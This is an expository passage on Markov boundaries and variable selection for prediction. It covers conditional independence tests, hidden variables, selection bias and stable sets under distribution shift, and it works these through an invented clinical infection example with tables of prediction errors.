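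The boundary is unique if the intersection property holds. This property requires that, given whatever else is known, if X adds nothing once W is known and W adds nothing once X is known, then X and W together add nothing. Duplicated columns violate it because each makes the other redundant, even though the pair is informative.

Statnikov and Aliferis also looked for multiple boundaries in artificial gene-expression data that closely imitated real measurements. Their algorithm, TIE*, finds one boundary, removes some variables from the data and searches again, keeping any new set that predicts equally well. The number of optimal sets it found fell at first as the sample grew, so some of the apparent duplication came from small samples. But the number then levelled off, staying between 160 and 644 in samples of 4,500 to 30,000. Excluding sets that contained others, the range was 53 to 279.

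Someone who only wants to predict in the same population can choose whichever boundary is cheapest to measure. A biologist looking for causes has to be more careful. In the three-gene example, one of the interchangeable genes causes the disease, and the other is associated with it only through the first.

### Finding a boundary in data

When nobody has drawn the graph, an algorithm can look for the boundary by testing for conditional independence. Margaritis and Thrun, in *Bayesian Network Induction via Local Neighborhoods*, introduced one called Grow-Shrink in 1999. It starts with an empty set S and has two phases:

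1. Growing: as long as some variable outside S is dependent on Y given S, add it to S.
2. Shrinking: as long as some variable in S is independent of Y given the rest of S, remove it.

The table shows how the algorithm runs on the infection example, assuming that every test gives the right answer and that the algorithm considers the variables in the order G, D, C, A, B.

| Phase | Variable tested | Given | Result | S afterwards |
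|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | G | nothing | dependent | G |
| Growing | D | G | independent | G |
| Growing | C | G | dependent | G, C |
| Growing | A | G, C | dependent | G, C, A |
| Growing | B | G, C, A | dependent | G, C, A, B |
| Growing | D | G, C, A, B | dependent | G, C, A, B, D |
| Shrinking | G | C, A, B, D | independent | C, A, B, D |

The algorithm adds crowding because it tests crowding before exposure, then removes it in the shrinking phase. The other four variables pass their tests in that phase and stay. Kidney function fails its first test and is added only after the marker, so the algorithm has to retest variables it has rejected. The run takes eleven tests. Trying every subset of the five candidates would mean comparing 32 sets, and with 40 candidates there would be more than a trillion.

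Grow-Shrink can fail even with perfect independence tests if the distribution is unfaithful. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) gives an example with three fair coins. The target is 1 with probability 0.9 if the number of heads is odd and with probability 0.1 if it is even. All three coins together predict the target with 90% accuracy, but any one or two of them are independent of it. The algorithm first tests each coin on its own, finds no dependence and returns the empty set.

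Grow-Shrink can also miss part of the boundary in small samples when the distribution is faithful. Lee and colleagues changed the rule so that the target was usually 1 when exactly one coin landed heads, which makes each coin informative by itself. Grow-Shrink found only 28% of the boundary on average with 100 observations, but all of it with 1,000. A version that also checked for dependences that appear only when one or two other variables are known found the whole boundary with 100 observations. However, the number of combinations to check in such a search grows quickly with the number of variables.

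Other algorithms score each candidate set instead of testing for independence. In *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning*, Nguyen, Duong and colleagues (2026) use the conditional entropy H(Y | S), which measures how uncertain Y remains once S is known. The boundary is the smallest set that minimises this entropy. If all the variables are normally distributed, as in the infection example, the entropy is ½ log(2πe · R(S)), so minimising it also minimises the squared error. For other distributions, they train one neural network to estimate the entropy for any subset, and then search greedily. They argue that methods based on tests need sample sizes that grow exponentially with the size of the boundary, and that an early mistake in these methods can lead to others.

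### Why conditional independence is hard to test

Testing whether two variables are independent is relatively easy without conditioning on anything. Shuffling one column destroys any link between them, so a statistician can compare the association in the real data with the associations after many shuffles. If the test conditions on variables that take only a few values, the statistician can shuffle within each group of patients who share those values. But ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 groups, and if 1,000 patients are spread evenly over them, most groups will have one patient or none, too few to shuffle.

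With a continuous variable such as exposure, no two patients have exactly the same value, so a test has to treat patients with similar exposures as comparable. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test can do this reliably for all distributions. If a test reports a false dependence at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent distribution, it also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time, however large the sample. It is therefore no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

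*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the reason with a variable Z that affects two others only through its thirtieth decimal place. Each of the two equals that digit plus its own standard normal noise. Their correlation is about 0.89, and remains so among patients whose values of Z agree to ten decimal places. But the two are independent given the exact value of Z. No realistic data set could distinguish this from a direct link between them, so a test that avoids false alarms in all such cases must also miss the link when it is real.

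Useful tests have to assume that the world is less perverse than this. Shah and Peters propose a test for whether X and Y are independent given Z, which they call the generalised covariance measure. It has three steps:

1. Predict X from Z with any suitable regression method, and keep the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted values).
2. Do the same for Y.
3. Check whether the two sets of residuals are correlated.

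The false positive rate approaches the intended level as the sample grows, provided that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of observations. This replaces an obscure assumption about the joint distribution with a more familiar one about how accurate the two regressions are. The test can still miss a dependence if X and Y rise together when Z is high and move in opposite directions when Z is low, because the two patterns can cancel.

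He and colleagues doubt that examples like the one with the thirtieth decimal place explain why popular tests fail so often in practice, and they attribute the false positives to ordinary regression errors. If both regressions miss the same bend in the effect of Z, both sets of residuals still depend on Z, which makes them correlated. They also found that tuning a more flexible test to detect more kinds of dependence tends to produce more false positives. The test in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) is more robust to such estimation errors when the data arrive over time, but Shah and Peters's result still applies to it.

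In the infection example, the equations are linear and the noise is normal, so a doctor who knew this could test partial correlations. For real records, any estimated boundary depends on assumptions like these and will sometimes include unnecessary variables or omit necessary ones.

### Why selecting variables helps at all

The full table is also a Markov blanket, so with unlimited data a model trained on every column would reach the same error as one trained on the boundary. Dropping columns can improve predictions only because samples are finite and the model has to estimate each column's weight from them.

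For least squares regression, we can calculate the cost exactly. Let the table have n rows and p columns that include the boundary, and let σ² be the variance of Y once the boundary is known. For a new patient with measurements x, errors in the estimated coefficients add σ²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x to the expected squared error, where X now stands for the training table. If the measurements are normal with mean zero and covariance Σ, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1), and the average of xᵀΣ⁻¹x is p. The expected error is therefore

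σ² + σ²p/(n − p − 1)

This holds when n is greater than p + 1. With 1,000 rows and 400 columns, the excess is (400/599)σ², or 0.67σ². If only 20 of those columns belong to the boundary, regressing on those 20 alone gives an excess of (20/979)σ², or 0.02σ². The first regression has about 63% more squared error than the second, although both include the whole boundary.

Unneeded variables can add so much error that an insufficient set predicts better than the full table. Suppose the hospital's table has 400 columns, but only exposure, fever, the marker and kidney function matter. With 1,000 patients, a regression on all 400 columns has an expected error of 0.56, compared with 0.33 for a regression on those four. A regression on exposure and fever alone has an expected error of 0.50, which is still lower than the full table's, even though it omits two useful measurements. The full table becomes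 more accurate than this pair only at about 1,200 patients.

### How much the boundary helps modern models

Least squares has no built-in way to ignore useless columns, but many newer methods do. To measure how much knowing the boundary would help these methods, Wan and Liu generated 3,450 artificial prediction tasks from random causal graphs. Each table had 1,000 rows and between 40 and 1,000 candidate columns. The equations came from six families, some linear and some nonlinear, with various kinds of noise. Because Wan and Liu had generated the graphs, they knew the true boundary for each task. They trained six kinds of model, once on all the columns and once on only the true boundary, and compared the root mean squared errors.

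| Model | How it works | Median reduction in error from using the true boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | linear, shrinks all coefficients towards zero | 35% |
| Multilayer perceptron | standard neural network | 24% |
| TabICL | network pre-trained on synthetic tables | 18% |
| TabPFN | network pre-trained on synthetic tables | 12% |
| XGBoost | combines many decision trees | 4% |
| LASSO | linear, sets many coefficients to exactly zero | 2% |

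LASSO and XGBoost gain little because they already ignore many columns. TabPFN and TabICL take a whole table as input and predict without further training. Their developers rely on them to discount useless columns, but the gains of 12% and 18% suggest that the models do so only partly.

The gains were small in tables with fewer than 200 columns and grew as the tables widened and the boundary made up a smaller share of the columns. The family of equations made little difference. Spouses mattered, as the theory predicts. In wide tables, both ridge regression and TabPFN predicted clearly worse when Wan and Liu kept only the parents and children than when they kept the full boundary.

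In practice, the boundary has to be estimated. Wan and Liu tried Grow-Shrink, a related method called HITON-MB, and GES, which searches for the whole graph that best fits the data. The last three columns of the table give the share of tasks in which a model trained on the estimated boundary beat the same model trained on all the variables.

| Columns | Algorithm | Boundary variables found | Selected variables that belong | Ridge wins | XGBoost wins | TabPFN wins |
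|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | GES | 33% | 83% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| 40 | HITON-MB | 43% | 76% | 11% | 25% | 5% |
| 40 | Grow-Shrink | 69% | 84% | 49% | 49% | 21% |
| 200 | HITON-MB | 49% | 82% | 58% | 56% | 1% |
| 200 | Grow-Shrink | 75% | 57% | 99% | 78% | 37% |

Wan and Liu conclude that predicting from an estimated boundary rarely beats predicting from the full table, which is fair for TabPFN but too strong for ridge regression with 200 columns, where Grow-Shrink helped in nearly every task. The algorithms were also too slow for the tables where they would have been most useful. GES finished none of the tasks with 100 columns within the computing budget, and the other two algorithms reached their limit at about 200 columns, roughly where the gains from the true boundary start to become large.

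At 200 columns, Grow-Shrink selected many more surplus variables than HITON-MB but missed fewer necessary ones, and it won more often with all three models. To compare the two kinds of error directly, Wan and Liu took the true boundaries and either removed some members or added some outsiders. In every comparison they report, missing a variable harmed predictions more than including a surplus one. The ratio of the two harms was largest for LASSO, which can ignore surplus columns with almost no loss of accuracy. It was smaller for ridge regression and shrank as the tables widened. They would expect a set to give TabPFN better predictions than the full table only if it included at least roughly 80% of the boundary.

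The formula for least squares explains this imbalance. A surplus column adds roughly σ²/n to the error, which shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, but the error from omitting a needed variable remains. In the infection example with 1,000 patients, leaving out kidney function raises the error as much as adding about 165 useless columns. With 10,000 patients, the equivalent is more than 1,600 columns. The comparison reverses only in a tiny sample. With nine patients, the expected error is 0.64 without kidney function and 0.67 with it, because the data are too few to estimate a fourth coefficient well.

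These tasks were all synthetic, the models were not tuned to each task, and the targets were all numbers rather than categories. Aliferis, Statnikov and Tsamardinos (2010) had earlier judged boundary discovery more favourably in *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection*, a study of classification on real data. Wan and Liu still consider the boundary a useful guide, but they argue that algorithms should stop trying to recover it exactly. They suggest training models like TabPFN to predict the boundary along with the target, with a larger penalty for missing a boundary variable than for including an unnecessary one. This is feasible because the synthetic tables used to train such models can come with known graphs.

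## How hidden variables and selected samples change the smallest set

A hospital's table rarely contains every variable in the causal graph. When a member of the Markov boundary is hidden, the doctor needs the smallest sufficient set among the variables that remain. Removing the hidden member from the original boundary does not always produce that set.

Suppose nobody can measure exposure (C). Removing it leaves fever, the marker and kidney function, which predict severity with a mean squared error of 3/7, or about 0.43. Adding household crowding (G) lowers the error to 0.4, because nothing blocks the path G → C → Y when C is hidden, so crowding partly substitutes for exposure. The best prediction is then 0.2G + 0.4A + 0.4(B − D).

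| Hidden | Old boundary without the hidden members | Error | Smallest sufficient set | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A, B, D | 0.43 | G, A, B, D | 0.4 |
| D | C, A, B | 0.4 | C, A, B | 0.4 |
| B | C, A, D | 0.5 | C, A | 0.5 |
| C and D | A, B | 0.55 | G, A, B | 0.5 |

When kidney function (D) is hidden, no other variable replaces it in the smallest set, because the only variable that depends on it, the marker (B), is already there. Kidney function helps prediction only by correcting the marker, so it is useless if the marker is hidden instead.

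### Redrawing the graph without its hidden variables

Latent projection turns a graph with hidden variables into a graph of the observed variables alone. Richardson, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs*, define it with two rules for any pair of observed variables V and W:

- Draw an arrow V → W if the original graph has a route from V to W that follows the arrows and has only hidden variables, or none, in between.
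- Draw a bidirected edge V ↔ W if the original graph has a path between V and W with an arrowhead at each end, on which every variable in between is hidden and none is a collider. The simplest case is a hidden common cause, V ← H → W.

The same pair of variables can have both an arrow and a bidirected edge between them. *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (2026) points out that removing hidden variables in stages gives the same graph as removing them all at once, so the order of removal doesn't matter.

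Hiding exposure in the infection graph turns G → C → Y into G → Y. Exposure has only one child, so no bidirected edge appears. One does appear in a second invented example, where a doctor wants to predict how long a patient will take to recover from an operation (Y). Frailty (H) lengthens both recovery and the patient's time on a walking test (W). Knee pain (P) also lengthens the walking time but doesn't affect recovery. The equations are Y = H + e and W = P + H + e, where H, P and the two noise terms (both written e) are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

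| Known variables | Best prediction of recovery time | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 |
| W | W/3 | 5/3 |
| W, P | (W − P)/2 | 1.5 |
| H | H | 1 |
| H, W, P | H | 1 |

If the doctor could see frailty, it alone would be the boundary, and the walking test (W) and knee pain (P) would add nothing. Hospitals seldom record frailty, and removing it from the boundary leaves the empty set, which gives an error of 2. The smallest sufficient set among the observed variables is {W, P}, which shares no variables with the original boundary.

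Latent projection turns this graph into Y ↔ W ← P. We read it using m-separation, which works like d-separation but treats a bidirected edge as having an arrowhead at both ends. The walking test, W, is a collider because both edges have arrowheads there. Knee pain and recovery time are independent, but they have a correlation of −0.32 once the doctor knows the test result, because a patient who walked slowly without knee pain is probably frail.

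Richardson and colleagues state that a set of observed variables m-separates two others in the projected graph if and only if it d-separates them in the original graph.

### Districts and the new boundary

The district of a variable consists of the variable itself and everything that can be reached from it along bidirected edges alone. In the recovery example, the district of Y is {Y, W}. Xiang gives the Markov boundary in a projected graph without loops as the union of four groups, leaving out Y itself:

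- the district of Y
- the parents of every variable in that district
- the districts of Y's children
- the parents of every variable in those districts

If no variables are hidden, each district contains a single variable, and the list reduces to parents, children and spouses. *Local Learning for Covariate Selection in Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter description, in which the boundary contains every variable that shares an edge with Y, plus every variable joined to Y by a path on which all the variables in between are colliders.

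The proof extends the argument for fully observed graphs. Suppose the doctor knows every variable in the four groups, and a path runs from Y to some variable outside them. The path stays open while it runs through colliders, because the doctor knows them all. To leave the districts, it must pass through a variable that is not a collider. That variable is either a district member with an arrow out of it or a parent of a district member. The doctor knows both kinds, so the path is blocked.

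Every variable in the set is also necessary. On the path Y ↔ W₁ ↔ W₂ ← P, the set must include W₁ because an edge joins it to Y. Knowing W₁ opens the path from Y to W₂, so the set must include W₂. Knowing W₂ then opens the path to P, so the set must include P too.

In the infection example, the districts of the children matter because doctors do not observe kidney function directly. Laboratories instead measure creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Suppose creatinine is K = D + M + e, where M is muscle mass, e is noise, and both are standard normal. With D hidden, the graph contains Y → B ↔ K ← M. Creatinine is in the same district as the marker B, and muscle mass is a parent of that district, so both are in the boundary.

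| Known variables | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| C, A, B | 0.400 |
| C, A, B, creatinine | 0.385 |
| C, A, B, creatinine, muscle mass | 0.375 |
| C, A, B, D | 0.333 |

Muscle mass has no connection with infection, but it helps a predictor estimate how much of a high creatinine reading comes from the kidneys, and therefore how much of a high marker reading comes from the infection.

Hidden variables can make the boundary much larger. Suppose Y shares a hidden cause with W₁, W₁ shares another with W₂, and so on along a chain, with Y = H₁ + e and each Wᵢ = Hᵢ + Hᵢ₊₁ + e. The boundary then contains the whole chain, however long. But the error is 1.667 with W₁ alone, 1.625 with two variables and 1.619 with three, and it never falls below 1.618, so someone who had to pay for each measurement would stop after one or two.

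Hiding a variable can also remove every conditional independence from the data. Richardson and colleagues discuss a graph with the arrows X₁ → X₂, X₁ → X₃, X₂ → X₃ and X₃ → X₄, plus a variable X₀ that affects X₂ and X₄. The boundary of X₄ is {X₀, X₃}. If X₀ is hidden, the boundary becomes {X₁, X₂, X₃}, and no two of the four observed variables are independent given any set of the others. The graph still implies that averaging P(X₄ | X₁, X₂, X₃) over the distribution of X₂ given X₁ gives a result that does not depend on X₁. Data can therefore count against such a graph even when there are no conditional independences to test.

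### Samples selected on a common effect

Some data sets leave out people as well as variables. A hospital's records cover only the patients it admitted, and a survey covers only those who answered. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 2013), a paper from 1995, represents this by adding a selection variable S to the graph. S equals 1 for everyone in the sample, so every calculation from the data is conditional on S = 1. If two variables both affect S, then S is a collider that the analyst has conditioned on without choosing to. A larger sample reduces random error but does not undo this conditioning.

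*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) describes a case like the earlier car example, but with a mechanic who sees only cars that won't start. If batteries and starter motors fail independently, each in one car in ten, the two faults have a correlation of −0.9 among the cars in the garage, where a working starter always means a dead battery. Among all cars, the chance of a dead battery is still 10% when the starter works, so a predictor trained in the garage would be badly wrong about cars in general.

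Selection can add a variable to the boundary even if the table contains every variable in the graph. In the infection example, suppose the hospital admits a patient only if Y + G is above zero, because people in crowded homes are harder to isolate. This adds the path Y → S ← G, which is open in the records because they include only admitted patients.

Two admitted patients have exposure, fever, marker and kidney function values that give an estimated severity of 1, with a variance of 1/3. The first has a crowding score of 1, so admission implies only that the severity is above −1. That was already almost certain, so the best guess stays at 1.00. The second has a crowding score of −1, so the severity must be above 1, and the best guess rises to 1.46. Because the best guess depends on crowding, the boundary among admitted patients is {G, C, A, B, D}.

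Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* that earlier descriptions of the boundary allowed for hidden variables but not for selection. Their general definition uses a maximal ancestral graph, which has at most one edge between any two variables and allows undirected edges as well as arrows and bidirected edges. An undirected edge can appear between two variables that both affect selection. The boundary consists of the four groups above plus the target's undirected neighbours.

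In the admission example, exposure, crowding and severity all affect admission, directly or indirectly, so exposure and crowding are undirected neighbours of severity. Fever and the marker are children of severity, and kidney function is a spouse. These are the five variables.

Li and colleagues also prove that, under faithfulness, a variable belongs to this boundary exactly when it is dependent on the target given all the other observed variables. So an algorithm can find the boundary in the selected data with one test per variable, without knowing what was hidden or how the sample was chosen. But each test conditions on all the other observed variables at once, which makes it unreliable when there are many of them.

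Their motivating example combines selection with a hidden cause. Biologists often grow cells for several generations before measuring gene activity, and the fastest-growing cells take over the culture. Suppose genes 1 and 2 both affect growth, while an unmeasured regulator affects genes 2 and 3. Gene 1 carries no information about gene 3 in the original cells, but it does in the cultured cells, through the path gene 1 → S ← gene 2 ← regulator → gene 3. Knowing gene 2's activity blocks this path, so gene 1 helps predict gene 3 only if gene 2 is missing from the data.

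Chen and colleagues instead use bidirected edges for selection as well as for hidden common causes. An analyst can then use the graph without knowing which of the two produced an edge, but can no longer read the effects of interventions on variables that affect selection from the graph in the usual way. They quote Pearl's advice to assume a bidirected edge between every pair of variables and to delete one only for a good reason. For prediction, following this advice gives a boundary that contains every column in the table. To drop a column based on the graph alone, an analyst therefore has to know that certain hidden causes and selection effects are absent.

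Selection can mislead even without a collider. *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020) describes a voting survey in which a shared cause affects both who takes part and how they vote, and classes the resulting bias as ordinary confounding. For prediction, this kind is easier to handle if the shared cause is in the table. When a set of variables d-separates the target from S, the target has the same distribution given that set inside and outside the sample. If the hospital admitted patients based on exposure alone, a model trained on {C, A, B, D} in the admitted patients would also be right for people at home. If severity itself affects admission, an arrow runs from Y to S and no set can d-separate them.

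### Variables that are unavailable or different at deployment

A variable can be present in the training table but hidden when the doctor needs the prediction. For example, hospitals finalise diagnostic billing codes only after discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, using records of 422,534 admissions. The models reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, meaning they gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor about 97% to 98% of the time.

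The most useful codes included brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care. In a causal graph, many such codes are effects of the patient's decline or death, so they belong to the boundary in the finished record. But they are hidden while the patient is still being treated. Projecting the graph onto the variables known at the time of prediction gives the boundary that a doctor can use.

Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 prediction studies based on the same family of databases. Of the 92 that predicted an event during the current admission, 37 used that admission's codes, although the databases' documentation warns against it. The review does not show how much of each model's accuracy came from the codes. Doctors also know some diagnoses, such as diabetes, from the start. Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the time of prediction in advance and using only data the record system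 had stored by then.

Other variables are available for only some patients. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists ways this happens in working software: one field goes missing more often, a failed link to another table removes a whole group of fields, or an update arrives late. The paper proposes reproducing these failures on existing data to see how they affect a model's predictions.

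The way the software fills in a missing measurement affects the prediction error. Suppose the thermometer readings in the infection example are missing for reasons unrelated to the patients. Putting the average fever, 0, into the usual formula gives ⅓(C + B − D), which has an error of 0.78. A formula fitted without fever, ½(C + B − D), has an error of 0.5. Estimating the missing fever from the other measurements and putting that estimate into the usual formula gives the same result as the formula fitted without fever.

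Missing values can also be informative. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) describes predicting severe brain injury from whether a patient takes blood-thinning drugs. Patients with a brain injury may be unable to say what they take, so a missing answer is evidence of injury. In the graph, whether the answer is missing is a child of the target. A model can therefore predict two different quantities, the probability of injury given the recorded values or the probability given both those values and the pattern of missing ones.

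Training a separate model for each pattern of missing values can estimate the second quantity whatever causes the values to be missing, as long as the causes stay the same and each pattern has enough data. Five predictors can produce 32 patterns. Catoire and colleagues note that the better-known requirement, that whether a value is missing depends only on recorded values, is needed for standard estimates of a model's parameters but not for good prediction.

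A model that uses the pattern of missing data also depends on the staff's recording habits, as with the timing features in Pike's intensive-care study. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls changes in what staff record and when "clinical presence shift". Such a change can make a trained model unsuitable even if the patients and their outcomes stay the same.

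Finally, a variable may keep its name while its measurement changes. Hospitals that moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnostic codes may have changed how they recorded the same illness, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* found that when measurements are more precise in the training data than in later use, accuracy falls and the predicted probabilities become too extreme. When they are less precise in training, accuracy tends to improve in later use, but the predictions are too close to the average.

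In the infection example, suppose patients start taking their own temperature at home, and the variance of the noise in fever rises from 1 to 4. The graph has not changed, and fever still belongs to the boundary, but the error of the old formula, ⅓(C + A + B − D), is now 0.67. Refitting without fever reduces the error to 0.5, and keeping fever with a smaller weight reduces it to 0.44. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* recommends estimating such losses in accuracy before a model goes into use, but an analyst can do this only for anticipated changes.

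## Which sets of variables stay reliable when the environment changes

The infection equations include a term for the hospital, E, but the graph so far does not. Once E is in the graph, a doctor can use d-separation to work out, before seeing any data from another hospital, which predictions will still be right there.

### Adding the environment to the graph

An environment node, E, is a variable with no parents and an arrow into every variable whose equation or noise may differ between environments. In the infection graph, only the equation for the marker, B, contains E, so we add one arrow, E → B.

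A set of variables S is stable if the target Y has the same distribution given S in every environment considered. This holds whenever S d-separates Y from the environment E. Suppose Y is severity and E is each patient's hospital, chosen at random. If S d-separates them, then by soundness P(Y | S, E) = P(Y | S), so among patients with the same values of S, severity has the same distribution in every hospital.

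The only path from E to severity is E → B ← Y. The collider B blocks this path if the doctor knows only exposure and fever, so {C, A} is stable. Knowing the marker opens the path, so {C, A, B} is not stable. For example, a marker reading of 3 suggests a milder infection if the laboratory's readings run high.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that the converse, that a stable set leaves no path open, needs faithfulness. Without it, a set can be stable despite an open path if the effects of two changes happen to cancel.

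The idea behind the criterion is older than causal graphs. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who wrote about models of intervention in the 1940s, with first formalising the claim that a model predicting a target from its direct causes stays valid when someone intervenes on the other variables. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) represent differences between two populations in a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes that point to the variables whose function or noise might differ between the populations. The word "selection" here does not refer to how patients get into a sample. The extra nodes indicate where the two populations' models might differ and are not ordinary random variables (*Variable selection for transportability*, 2019).

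Pearl and Bareinboim mainly wanted to know when an experiment's result in one population applies to another. For that purpose, *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes a similar criterion, s-admissibility, which requires a set to d-separate the extra nodes from the outcome when the experimenter controls the treatment.

### What the criterion assumes

The doctor has to know where the arrows from E go, and can't learn this from one hospital's data alone. Even data from both populations may not be enough. In an example from Pearl and Bareinboim, researchers have run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's average effect in New York, where people have different language skills. Language skills don't affect the outcome, but they are related to age, which does affect it and wasn't recorded. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos and just acquire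 the skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment, but if New Yorkers are older, it may not. The recorded variables could have the same distributions in both cases, so the researchers might not be able to tell from the data which case they are in.

Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this knowledge is more demanding than the knowledge needed to draw a graph for one population. A cautious doctor can add an arrow from E to any variable that might change, but each new arrow can leave fewer stable sets to choose from. If E has arrows into every variable, including the target, the two populations share no mechanism and nothing learned in one applies to the other.

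The criterion also requires that there be no arrow from E to Y, because no set of variables could block such an arrow. In the infection example, this means that the same exposure leads to the same distribution of severity everywhere. The assumption would fail if the strain of the germ at the second hospital were more dangerous.

Stability guarantees that the relationship between S and the target stays the same, but the prediction error can still change. In linear models with normal noise, the error is constant too. But if severity were harder to predict in heavily exposed patients, a hospital with many such patients would see larger errors even with the correct formula. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) points out that a fitted model may also be wrong for values outside its training range.

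### Predicting from direct causes alone

If E has no arrow into Y and every parent of Y is observed, the parents form a stable set. A path from E that reaches Y through a parent is blocked because that parent is known and has an arrow out of it on the path. A path that reaches Y through a child has arrows pointing out of both E and Y, so two arrowheads must meet at a collider between them. The collider nearest to Y is a descendant of Y. Because the graph has no loops, neither this collider nor any of its descendants can be a parent of Y. Only the parents are known, so the path is blocked.

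Severity's only parent is exposure, which predicts severity with an error of 1. The error stays at 1 no matter how crowding, exposure, fever, the marker or kidney function changes at the next hospital.

There is also a worst-case argument for using only the parents. Suppose other hospitals can change every equation except the one for severity, by any amount. If a linear formula gives fever any weight, its error has no upper limit, because a hospital could raise or lower every patient's temperature without affecting the infection. The same is true of the marker, kidney function and crowding. The weight on exposure must be 1, because otherwise the error grows without limit as exposure increases. The only formula left predicts that severity equals exposure. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) states more generally that, for linear models, the causal coefficients minimise the largest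 error over a sufficiently rich set of environments.

The parents are less useful if one of them is missing from the records. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions and the Tradeoff Between Stability and Performance*, discuss a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia using hospital data. The model predicted a lower risk for people with asthma because the hospital tended to send them directly to intensive care. The plan was to use such predictions to decide whom to admit, so this mistake could be deadly. In the graph, the admission policy is a shifted mechanism on the path E → intensive care → death. If the records showed who received intensive care, conditioning on that variable would block this path.

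Sometimes the target's parents are the only useful features. *Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard disk's daily diagnostic readings to predict whether it will fail at the end of a 90-day period. A failure at the end cannot cause earlier readings, so the target has no children among the features, and therefore no spouses. If no variables are hidden, the Markov boundary consists of the parents alone and is stable, so accuracy and stability do not conflict. In a real disk, however, unmeasured wear may cause both the readings and the failure. The readings would then be proxies for a cause, and their relationship to failure could change.

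### The stable blanket

Assuming that everything except the severity equation may change is very pessimistic. If only the laboratory's calibration differs, fever is as reliable as exposure, although it is an effect of the infection. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, define a set that keeps such effects, the stable blanket. When all the variables are observed, it can be constructed as follows:

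1. Exclude every child of Y that has an arrow from E.
2. Exclude all descendants of those children.
3. Take the parents of Y, its remaining children, and the other parents of those remaining children.

In the infection example, step 1 excludes the marker, which has no descendants. Step 3 includes exposure, the only parent, and fever, the only remaining child. Kidney function is left out because it was useful only for correcting the marker. The stable blanket is therefore {C, A}.

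The table gives the stable blanket for other possible shifts, with its error from the infection equations.

| E has an arrow into | Stable blanket | Error | Is the full boundary {C, A, B, D} stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, C or D | C, A, B, D | 1/3 | yes |
| A | C, B, D | 0.5 | no |
| B | C, A | 0.5 | no |
| A and B | C | 1 | no |

The stable blanket contains all of the target's parents and is contained in the target's Markov boundary. It equals the Markov boundary if nothing shifts, and the set of parents if every variable except the target shifts.

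The proof that no other stable set predicts better first shows that a set that d-separates Y from E cannot contain any excluded variable. If K is a child of Y with an arrow from E, then knowing K or any of its descendants opens the path E → K ← Y. Measuring more variables cannot close this path, because K is the only variable between E and Y on it.

Among the non-excluded variables, the stable blanket serves as a Markov boundary. Once it is known, the other non-excluded variables add no information about Y, for the same reason that parents, children and spouses are enough in the full graph. Wan and Liu's argument for the Markov boundary therefore applies here too, so no other set of non-excluded variables has a lower mean squared error.

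The stable blanket must also be stable. As before, the parents block any path from E that reaches Y through a parent. If a path through a remaining child K leaves K along an outgoing arrow, K blocks it. If the path goes to another parent of K, that parent is also known and blocks it. This other parent cannot be E, because K would then have been excluded. A path through an excluded child has a collider at that child or further downstream. The path is blocked because the collider and all its descendants are excluded and therefore unknown.

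Pfister and colleagues proved that the stable blanket has the lowest average error across environments of any stable set. Kühne and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that, within each environment, no function of the non-excluded variables has a lower error than the best prediction from the stable blanket. The stable blanket therefore predicts at least as well as the parents in every environment.

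### Errors after a shift in the marker

Suppose the second hospital's laboratory gives readings c higher, so E = c in the equation for B. The doctor keeps using the formulas from the training hospital, and the table shows their mean squared errors.

| Variables used | Error | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (parents) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C, A (stable blanket) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
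| C, A, B | 0.4 + 0.04c² | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| C, A, B, D (Markov boundary) | 1/3 + c²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

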